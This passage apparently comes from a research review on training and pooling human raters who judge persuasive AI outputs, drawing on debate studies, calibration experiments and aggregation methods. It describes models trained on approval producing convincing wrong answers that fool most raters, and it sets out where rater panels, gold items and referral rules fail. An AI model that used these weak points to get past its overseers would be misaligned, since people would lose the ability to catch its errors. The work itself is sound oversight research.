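| Art history lecture | 57% to 71% | 17.6 to 18.4 | 0.054 to 0.092 | 0.287 to 0.233 |
| None | 58% to 60% | 18.8 to 16.8 | 0.055 to 0.056 | 0.286 to 0.273 |

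The calibration graph reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. The lecture improved resolution and accuracy but left students just as overconfident, because their average confidence rose from about 75% to 90% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. On the easier slides, the lecture increased overconfidence from 4 to 11 points, evidently because students thought they had learned more art history than they had.

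Compared with the control group, the calibration graph significantly reduced overconfidence only on the hard slides, by about 6 points. On the broader measure of miscalibration, the two groups did not differ significantly for either set of slides. All the students had heard a short explanation of calibration at the start, which may have narrowed the gap. They were tested the same day on new slides from the same four periods, so the experiment shows carry-over to new items but did not test carry-over to a new task.

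The lecture gave the larger improvement in Brier score on the hard slides despite the overconfidence, so an employer who wants more accurate verdicts should teach raters the subject. But teaching only the subject may be risky for an employer who accepts every verdict above 90% confidence, because the lecture pushed many more judgements towards the top of the scale. Raters of persuasive outputs probably need both kinds of training, since they address different problems.

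### Trained judges or selected judges

Khan and colleagues gave their debate judges practice questions, a selection test and calibration training. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers with good general reasoning skills and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges answered 24 questions and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 harder questions without seeing the answers, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to keep.

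The researchers dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as poor, which left 21 judges. The researchers avoided selecting on accuracy because an employer may not know the correct answers to hard questions. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

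Agreement worked as a substitute for accuracy here because most judges were usually right. But selecting judges for agreement, like paying them for it, penalizes a judge who notices a persuasive error that the others miss.

During the first week, judges also saw an overall score based on the quadratic rule, which rewards honest probabilities. Many concluded that they could maximise it by reporting the highest possible confidence on every question, the opposite of what the researchers intended. After choosing the 21 judges, the researchers removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

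The selected judges then made about 110 practice judgements each, without feedback, before the main test. As described earlier, they were underconfident after debates. One would expect this from training that mainly lowers confidence, but also from anybody on a task with 88% accuracy. The study had no untrained group and did not compare the judges' calibration before and after the game, so it can't separate the effects of training, selection, practice and easy questions.

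Khan and colleagues deliberately trained judges on easier questions than those in the main test, because employers are likely to have correct answers only for easy questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest a risk in this. If training sets people's confidence at a level that suits easy questions, they will be overconfident on hard ones. Khan and colleagues' judges may have avoided this because debate made the hard questions much easier to answer.

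Khan and colleagues also analysed the 161 wrong judgements in their main test, which gives some idea of what better training could have prevented. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. Judges' errors of all kinds, including false leaps of logic and slips in entering the answer, accounted for at most 36%. Most wrong verdicts after debates therefore came from what the judges were shown, and training judges can't supply quotations that the debaters left out.

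After consultancies, more of the errors seemed like ones a judge could learn to avoid. In 14% of the wrong verdicts, the judge sided with the consultant despite a lack of plausible evidence. The most common problem was still that key evidence never appeared, and in some consultancies another model asked the questions, so the judge had no chance to look for it. Training could at least teach judges in that position to report less confidence when no one has challenged a one-sided argument.

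### Recognising a misleading argument

Liu and colleagues found little sign that recognising persuasive tricks leads to better verdicts, so warning raters about them, perhaps the most obvious training, may not help. After judging a debate about a detective story, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing, which side had done it, and how. Of the 297 people who judged a debate with a manipulative style, 88 identified the side that used it. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants, but were about as likely to be right about the culprit (52% against 51%).

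Resisting the style did not help in the experiment because the truthful side used it as often as the other side did, so a judge who always voted against it would be right half the time. Voting against a persuasive style improves accuracy only if the style is more common in wrong arguments, and a model trained on human approval may use it for right and wrong answers alike. Raters would need to learn to set the style aside and judge the evidence.

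Even the gap between 48% and 63% may not show resistance. Participants answered the questions about bias after choosing a culprit, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased. Only an experiment that taught some participants to recognise the style before they judged could show that recognition changes verdicts.

Participants were also poor at recognising manipulation. When a debate contained a manipulative style, 55% reported bias, but so did 49% of those who read a debate without one. Noticing bias did not protect participants, since those who reported it chose the manipulative side slightly more often than those who did not, though this difference could be chance. Raters trained to look for manipulation might therefore report it even where there is none, and become more cautious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

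Experience judging or taking part in debates was not associated with higher accuracy either. People very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity, but this was one of many comparisons and only just significant. Participants who said they knew the particular kind of bias were no less likely to follow it. All of these measures were self-reported, and most of the participants' experience had probably come without systematic feedback about when they had been wrong.

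Attention to evidence looks more promising, but the results depend on the story. People who relied on physical evidence were more accurate in only one of the two stories where this was common. In that story, about a stolen diamond necklace, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. Many of those 16 focused on a colonel's large pockets and overlooked heel marks that pointed to the culprit. In the other story, about a missing quarterback, 63% of people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 76% of those who did not.

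A rule such as "look for physical evidence" would have helped with one story and perhaps hurt with the other. Raters need to learn which evidence would differ if the answer were wrong, and that varies by task. It may be a sentence in the source when they judge a summary, or a test with unusual input when they judge a program. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges consider evidence, logic and replies to objections before deciding, and mention that such methods have made courtroom decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, because a checklist can also lead everyone to the same mistake.

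### A schedule of gold items

Training can use gold items, whose correct answers the employer knows, to give raters both feedback on their confidence and practice in finding errors. The experiments above suggest how to organise this training.

A rater would begin by stating a probability for each of a block of gold items from the model they are going to judge. The block should include well-written wrong answers and clumsy right ones, so that raters can't use polish to judge correctness. It also has to be large enough to measure overconfidence precisely. For a rater who is right about 75% of the time, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way over 75 items, and about six over 200, the number in each of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions.

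The rater would then see how often they were right at each level of confidence, followed by an explanation of the errors they missed. The graph can correct the numbers, while the explanations show what to look for next time. Telling raters only whether each answer was right is riskier, since Kelly and Mandel cite research in which such feedback tipped people from overconfidence into underconfidence. (Other research they cite found that adding calibration graphs to such feedback brought no further benefit, so the evidence is mixed.)

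A second block of new items, with easy and hard ones scored separately, would test whether the rater can apply the feedback to new cases. If confidence has fallen equally on easy and hard items, the rater has learned to write lower numbers, but if it has fallen mainly on wrong answers, the rater's resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) has improved. Most of the gain in calibration comes from the first feedback, so later sessions should cover unfamiliar kinds of error rather than repeat the graph.

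After training, the employer can mix unmarked gold items into ordinary work and give feedback once enough have accumulated. Keeping some items out of all feedback guards against raters memorising answers. The same data can be used to correct raters' reported confidence statistically, but training may also help raters find errors.

The share of wrong answers among the gold items also affects calibration. Suppose half the training items are wrong, and a rater learns that answers with a certain look are correct 80% of the time, or odds of four to one. If 90% of the model's answers in ordinary work are correct, the odds for answers with that look rise to 36 to one, or 97%. A rater who keeps saying 80% will be 17 points underconfident about them. Employers may want extra wrong answers for practice in finding errors, but the mix should resemble the real work when raters are getting feedback on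 their confidence.

Well-chosen gold items can become out of date when the model changes. Suppose a rater finds no flaws in correct answers and misses the flaws in 45% of wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, 90% of the answers in which the rater finds no flaw are correct, so the rater learns to report 90% confidence in them. The table shows what happens if the model changes and the rater keeps reporting 90%.

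| Model | Answers correct | Wrong answers with no visible flaw | Correct when no flaw is visible | Rater who says 90% is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 45% | 90% | Calibrated |
| More persuasive | 80% | 90% | 82% | 8 points overconfident |
| More accurate | 95% | 45% | 98% | 8 points underconfident |
| More accurate and more persuasive | 95% | 90% | 95% | 5 points underconfident |

The rater can't tell from the outputs which of these changes has happened, because the more persuasive model's outputs hide the flaws that would reveal it. A general reminder to be less confident would help with only one of the three new models. Testing the rater on gold items from the original model wouldn't detect the problem, because the rater would still be perfectly calibrated on them.

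The employer therefore needs a fresh block of gold items from each new model before relying on raters' confidence in its answers. Feedback on those items can then make raters' confidence match their accuracy again. But with either of the more persuasive models, raters would still miss 90% of the wrong answers until someone found a way to detect those errors and taught it to them.

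## Combining and correcting several raters' judgements

One rater may notice a flaw that another misses, so employers often have several people judge the same output and combine their verdicts. This works when raters make different mistakes, but a persuasive wrong output tends to lead them all to make the same one.

### Majority vote

Suppose each of $n$ raters, an odd number, is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

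$$M_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every split in which more than half the raters are right. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if $p$ is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that much later work on pooling simply assumed that voters were this competent.

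The result reverses when each rater is right less than half the time. If a persuasive wrong output fools each rater with probability 65%, adding raters makes the group more likely to accept it. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted roughly that share of wrong answers about texts after the model was trained on approval.

| Raters | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority fooled, if each is fooled 65% of the time |
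|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 65% |
| 5 | 68% | 76% |
| 15 | 79% | 89% |
| 25 | 85% | 94% |

For this reason, *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes Condorcet's result as resting on a knife's edge. Good overall accuracy does not prevent the problem, because the vote on each output depends on how accurately raters judge that output. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a study of face matching, pooling judgements helped most on items that individuals got right about 70% of the time.

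*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why Condorcet's independence assumption so often fails. Jurors all see the same evidence rather than the crime itself, so an innocent person's hair blown to the scene by the wind can mislead every one of them. If the first ten jurors have wrongly acquitted someone, the eleventh probably will too.

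Raters who read the same output are in the same position. Let $m$ be the probability that the evidence points the right way, and let $p$ now be the probability that a rater interprets it as an ideal observer would. If $p$ is the same for all evidence, Dietrich and List's model gives

$$P(\text{majority right}) = m\,M_n(p) + (1-m)\bigl(1-M_n(p)\bigr)$$

Adding raters reduces mistakes of interpretation but doesn't correct for misleading evidence, so accuracy can't exceed $m$, the probability that the evidence points to the right answer. If $m = 0.8$ and each rater interprets the evidence correctly with probability $p = 0.7$, accuracy is 62% for a single rater, 70% for a majority vote of five, and 79% for a majority vote of 25.

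The damage to calibration is worse. Someone who knew that each rater was right 62% of the time and assumed their mistakes were independent would be 92% confident in a unanimous verdict from five of them. In this example, such verdicts are right only 79% of the time, and even a unanimous verdict from a thousand raters would justify no more than 80% confidence. Although hiring more people to read the same text could never give an organisation 95% confidence, it could reach that level by having raters look at different things, for instance by asking one to check the citations and another to redo the calculations.

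### Rules that use more than the votes

Other methods add information about the raters. Each relies on its own assumption about errors that raters share.

| Method | How it decides | What it assumes about shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answer with most votes wins | No error misleads more than half the raters |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Each vote counts in proportion to the rater's confidence | Raters who make the error are less sure than those who avoid it |
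| Averaged log-odds, extremised | The average is pushed away from 50% | Raters have separate evidence, so they share few errors |
| Dawid–Skene model | Votes count according to each rater's estimated error rates | Once the true answer is fixed, errors are independent |
| "Surprisingly popular" answer | The answer that gets more votes than people predicted wins | Some raters avoid the error and know that most others won't |

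A confidence-weighted vote accepts an output if

$$\sum_{i \text{ accepts}} c_i > \sum_{i \text{ rejects}} c_i$$

where $c_i$ is rater $i$'s confidence in their own verdict. Two raters who reject an output at 90% (a total of 1.80) therefore outvote three who accept it at 55% (1.65).

Averaging log-odds yields a pooled probability $P$ as well as a verdict. If $p_i$ is rater $i$'s probability that the output is correct, then

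$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{a}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With $a = 1$ this is a plain average, and five raters who each say 70% produce a pooled 70%. Setting $a$ above 1 is called extremizing. If the five raters had entirely separate evidence, and the output was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the correct setting would be $a = 5$, and the pooled probability would be 98.6%. If the same paragraph persuaded all five, $a = 1$ would be correct, because the other four reports would add no information. Raters of a persuasive output are usually closer to the second case, so extremizing would turn a mild error they share into near certainty.

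### Estimating who is reliable

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for compiling patients' records from observers who make mistakes, when nobody knows the true answers. The method estimates the answers and the observers' error rates together.

Let $\pi_k$ be the share of outputs whose true label is $k$ ("correct" or "wrong"), and let $\theta_m^{jk}$ be the probability that rater $m$ says $j$ when the truth is $k$. The analyst begins with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps, given here as in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). One step estimates each rater's error rates from the current labels:

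$$\theta_m^{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} P(y_i = k)}{\sum_i P(y_i = k)}$$

Here $z_{im}$ is rater $m$'s verdict on output $i$ and $y_i$ is the output's true label. The other step updates the labels from the error rates:

$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto \pi_k \prod_{m} \theta_m^{\,z_{im}k}$$

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Because the method estimates the two kinds of error separately, it can identify a rater who accepts nearly everything and treat that rater's rejections as much stronger evidence than their acceptances.

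Dawid and Skene's method helps when raters differ in skill or favour one answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, three of whom judged each item. When the raters' errors depended on the true label, the method recovered 88.1% of labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. In the simulations of *STABLEVAL* (2026), the method was also robust to panels in which up to 40% of raters were adversarial, but hard items raised the error of every method tested.

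Multiplying the $\theta$ terms is valid only if raters err independently. In the earlier example, two raters accept every polished answer and reject the rest, while a third checks everything and is always right. The majority vote marks the polished answers as correct. Measured against those labels, the first two raters look perfect and the third looks no better than chance, so the next step gives the third rater no weight. The procedure continues to label polished answers as correct, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three language models, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. In that case, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it starts from each model's true error rates.

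Adding item difficulty to the model doesn't solve this. In an extension called GLAD, rater $m$ labels item $i$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_m$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. In GLAD's usual form $\beta_i$ is positive, so even an extremely hard item only reduces a competent rater to guessing. The model therefore can't represent persuasive falsehoods, which make competent raters more likely to be wrong than right.

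The pooled probabilities can also be far too extreme. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the method to two sets of safety ratings, where people often disagree legitimately. The method gave its chosen label a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other, treating the minority's view as incompetence.

An employer can avoid most of this by estimating raters' error rates only from gold items. In the polish example, those items would show that the third rater should be trusted over the others.

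### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, looked for a way to find the correct answer when only a minority gives it. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is large and famous. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg.

Weighting votes by confidence didn't help, as both groups were about equally sure. But they differed in what they expected of other people. Those who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, which made "no" surprisingly popular. The rule chooses "yes" only if

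$$\text{actual share of yes votes} > \text{average predicted share of yes votes}$$

Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule based on votes and confidence alone can always find the right answer, even if everyone is perfectly rational. They describe two questions with the same split of votes. On both, everyone who answers "yes" is 67% sure and everyone who answers "no" is 83% sure, but the right answer is "no" to one and "yes" to the other. The questions differ in what people believed before they received any private information, and votes and confidence don't reveal that.

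Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the price of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain over majority vote was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, the one study that used paid online workers. These workers mostly predicted that others' answers would split near 50:50, which gave the rule little information. Many raters of model outputs are also paid online workers, so the rule may help less with their judgements.

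Whether the rule rejects a persuasive wrong output depends on what the dissenters know. Suppose 65% of raters accept the output and predict that 85% of people will, while the 35% who reject it have spotted a subtle flaw and predict that 70% will miss it. The average prediction is 80%, and because only 65% accept the output, the rule correctly rejects it. If the dissenters had only a vague doubt and predicted an even split, while the others predicted 65% acceptance, the average prediction would be 60% and the rule would accept the output. The rule would also fail if nobody had seen the flaw. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the evidence people have. Tests of the method on persuasive model outputs are hard to find.

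### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, directly tested what happens to confidence when most people are mistaken. Participants judged alone which of two lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger, and said how sure they were. Koriat deliberately included many items that most people would get wrong. Koriat then matched participants into 39 pairs who had never met, and took the more confident member's answer for each item.

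| Whose answer counts | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate member | 82.5% correct | 26.6% correct |
| More confident member | 85.9% correct | 19.9% correct |

Following the more confident member helped on ordinary items but hurt on misleading ones, where the less confident member was more accurate, at 31.9%. Koriat sorted the items by how people answered them, which guarantees low accuracy in the last column but doesn't explain why the more confident member did worse.

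Koriat argues that people become confident when the considerations that come to mind all favour one answer. Because people draw on much the same considerations, their confidence tracks how popular an answer is, and the popular answer is usually but not always right. A persuasive output gives every reader a ready set of considerations in its favour. In Koriat's experiments people judged lines and shapes, and nobody argued for an answer, so the size of the effect may be different for persuasive outputs. The direction is probably the same, which would undermine confidence-weighted voting on the outputs where an employer would most want its help.

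### Pooled verdicts after debates

Khan and colleagues had between four and eight judges answer each of the 47 questions under each procedure, then tried four ways of combining their answers: taking the most confident judge's answer, taking a majority vote, and weighting votes by confidence or by confidence squared. All four raised accuracy. The weighted votes raised it most, from 88% to between 95% and 98% in debate.

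With 47 questions, 98% means one wrong answer, and a second would have lowered the figure to about 96%. Still, 98% is close to what independent mistakes would produce, since five independent judges who are each right 88% of the time give a right majority 98.6% of the time. The judges evidently shared few errors. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling cancelled the judges' own lapses or the honest debaters' poor choices of quotation. It could have cancelled the latter if judges of the same question read different debates, because they would then have had partly separate evidence.

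Pooling also helped after consultancies, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers assigned each consultant's answer at random, so the judges whose judgements were pooled for a question had often heard consultants argue for opposite answers, and together had heard something like a debate. Raters who all read the same one-sided answer wouldn't get this benefit.

Combining verdicts may help with some formats and not others. When GPT-4 Turbo acted as a model judge and assessed each debate several times, taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by four percentage points, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first three votes. The same procedure lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point after consultancies.

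Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of people who had read the same debate about an unfamiliar technology. Each person had judged separately, and the researchers put them into 72 groups of three afterwards. The accuracy of the majority vote was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of this 19-point rise comes from the debate rather than from pooling, because both figures in each comparison are pooled. Individuals in these groups improved by 13 points, and pooling seems to have added the other 6 partly by lowering the starting accuracy. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 48% of the time before the debate, and when people are wrong more often than right, their majority vote is less accurate than their individual judgements.

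The results differ sharply depending on what people believed beforehand. The individual figures below cover everyone in the three experiments who started with a given belief, and the group figures cover groups in which most members started with it.

| Initial belief about the technology | Individuals right after debate | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | 83% | 86% |
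| False | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Pooling helped a lot where people were mostly right and not at all where they were mostly wrong. Each row had only 36 groups, but Condorcet's formula predicts this pattern, and the result is the closest thing to a test of pooling on debates that most judges got wrong.

Discussion didn't help either. People who discussed the debate in small groups were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. Among those who began with a false belief, accuracy stayed at 48%, but average confidence rose from 63 to 68 out of 100. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017) found that brief group discussions improved estimates of quantities, such as the number of goals in a World Cup. A group estimating a quantity can settle on a number between its members' guesses, which is often closer to the truth, but a group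 choosing between two statements can't compromise in this way.

### Correcting reports with gold items

Employers can also correct raters' reports directly. They collect a rater's confidence on gold items and fit a curve that converts each report into the share of such judgements that proved correct. A common form is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the reported confidence and $q$ the corrected one. A value of $\beta$ below 1 pulls extreme reports towards the middle, and $\alpha$ moves all reports up or down. For the rater of a hundred persuasive answers in the earlier example, $\alpha = 0.37$ and $\beta = 0.35$ turn 80% into 70% and 95% into 80%, which matches that rater's record. Like the rescaling in that example, the curve repairs miscalibration but can't restore lost resolution.

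Correcting raters' confidence can help a panel more than it helps each rater, because it also changes how much each rater's vote counts. Suppose one rater accepts an output at 95% confidence and another rejects it at 80%. A vote weighted by stated confidence accepts the output. But if gold items show that the first rater is right 70% of the time when reporting 95%, and the second is right 85% of the time when reporting 80%, the corrected vote rejects it. The employer can also fit a curve to the panel's pooled probability, which uses data to set the amount of extremizing. In the Dietrich and List example, this would show that confidence in the unanimous verdicts should be 79%, not 92%.

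All of this holds only while outputs persuade raters in the same way as the gold items did. If the employer applied the curve above to the plainly written answers from the same example, it would turn a report of 90% into 76%, which is 14 points too low because 90% of those answers were correct. If a newer model wrote so convincingly that only 60% of the answers rated at 95% were correct, the curve would still put them at 80%, which is 20 points too high. The size of these errors in practice is unclear, because experiments that fit such a curve to people's judgements of one model and test it on the next are hard to find.

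### Choosing a panel whose members err differently

A diverse panel helps if its members are fooled by different outputs. Differences in age, nationality or profession may not ensure this, but researchers can check with gold items. Suppose two raters each accept 40% of the wrong gold items. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept 16% of those items. If the overlap is actually 36%, the raters are accepting nearly all the same wrong items, and the second rater adds very little.

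Carro and colleagues tested diversity only with language models as judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels that mixed different models, while accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety mattered. Enlarging panels from three to seven members made no reliable difference.

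Using varied raters has limits when the answer is hard for anyone to verify. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that AI judges share a blind spot when they score an answer without working out their own, and that using more judges or more varied ones does not remove it. It recommends having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review.

### Sending doubtful cases to experts

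The simplest safeguard is to refer verdicts below a confidence threshold to experts. If the experts are always right, the mistakes that remain are the confident ones, and their share of all verdicts is

$$\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective accuracy})$$

At Khan and colleagues' threshold of 75%, experts would check 35 of every 100 debate verdicts, and about four of the original twelve mistakes would get through. At a threshold of 85 in Carro and colleagues' debates, experts would check about twice as many verdicts, 72 of every 100, but about seven mistakes would get through.

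Disagreement between judges can also trigger referral. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a scheme in which a person and a machine judge independently, and a further vote decides the verdict if they disagree. Agreement is evidence that the verdict is right as long as each judge is right more often than not, but this condition again fails for outputs that fool most judges.

The value of such a signal depends on whether persuasive wrong outputs fool raters independently or all together. In the table, five raters judge each output, and any output with too few votes for acceptance goes to an expert. Each rater accepts a correct output 80% of the time, independently of the others. In both of the last two columns, each rater accepts 65% of persuasive wrong outputs. The second-to-last column assumes that each of these outputs has a 65% chance of fooling each rater, independently of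 the others. The last column assumes that 65% of these outputs fool all five raters and the rest fool none.

| Votes needed to accept | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted, separate mistakes | Wrong outputs accepted, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 76% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 43% | 65% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 12% | 65% |

If raters make separate mistakes, requiring them all to approve an output catches most of the wrong outputs but sends two thirds of the correct ones to experts. If they make identical mistakes, the requirement sends just as many correct outputs to experts without catching any more wrong ones. An employer can't tell which case applies from a false positive rate averaged over raters and outputs, such as the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

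Rules that rely on raters' doubt can't find errors that every rater was sure about. The employer can find some of these errors by having experts check a random sample of the verdicts that everyone was sure of. If 5% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. If 1% are wrong, the figure is 63%. The experts need enough time and access to sources to check the work properly, or the output may persuade them too. The outputs they check also become gold items from the current model, which the employer needs to refit the correction curve.
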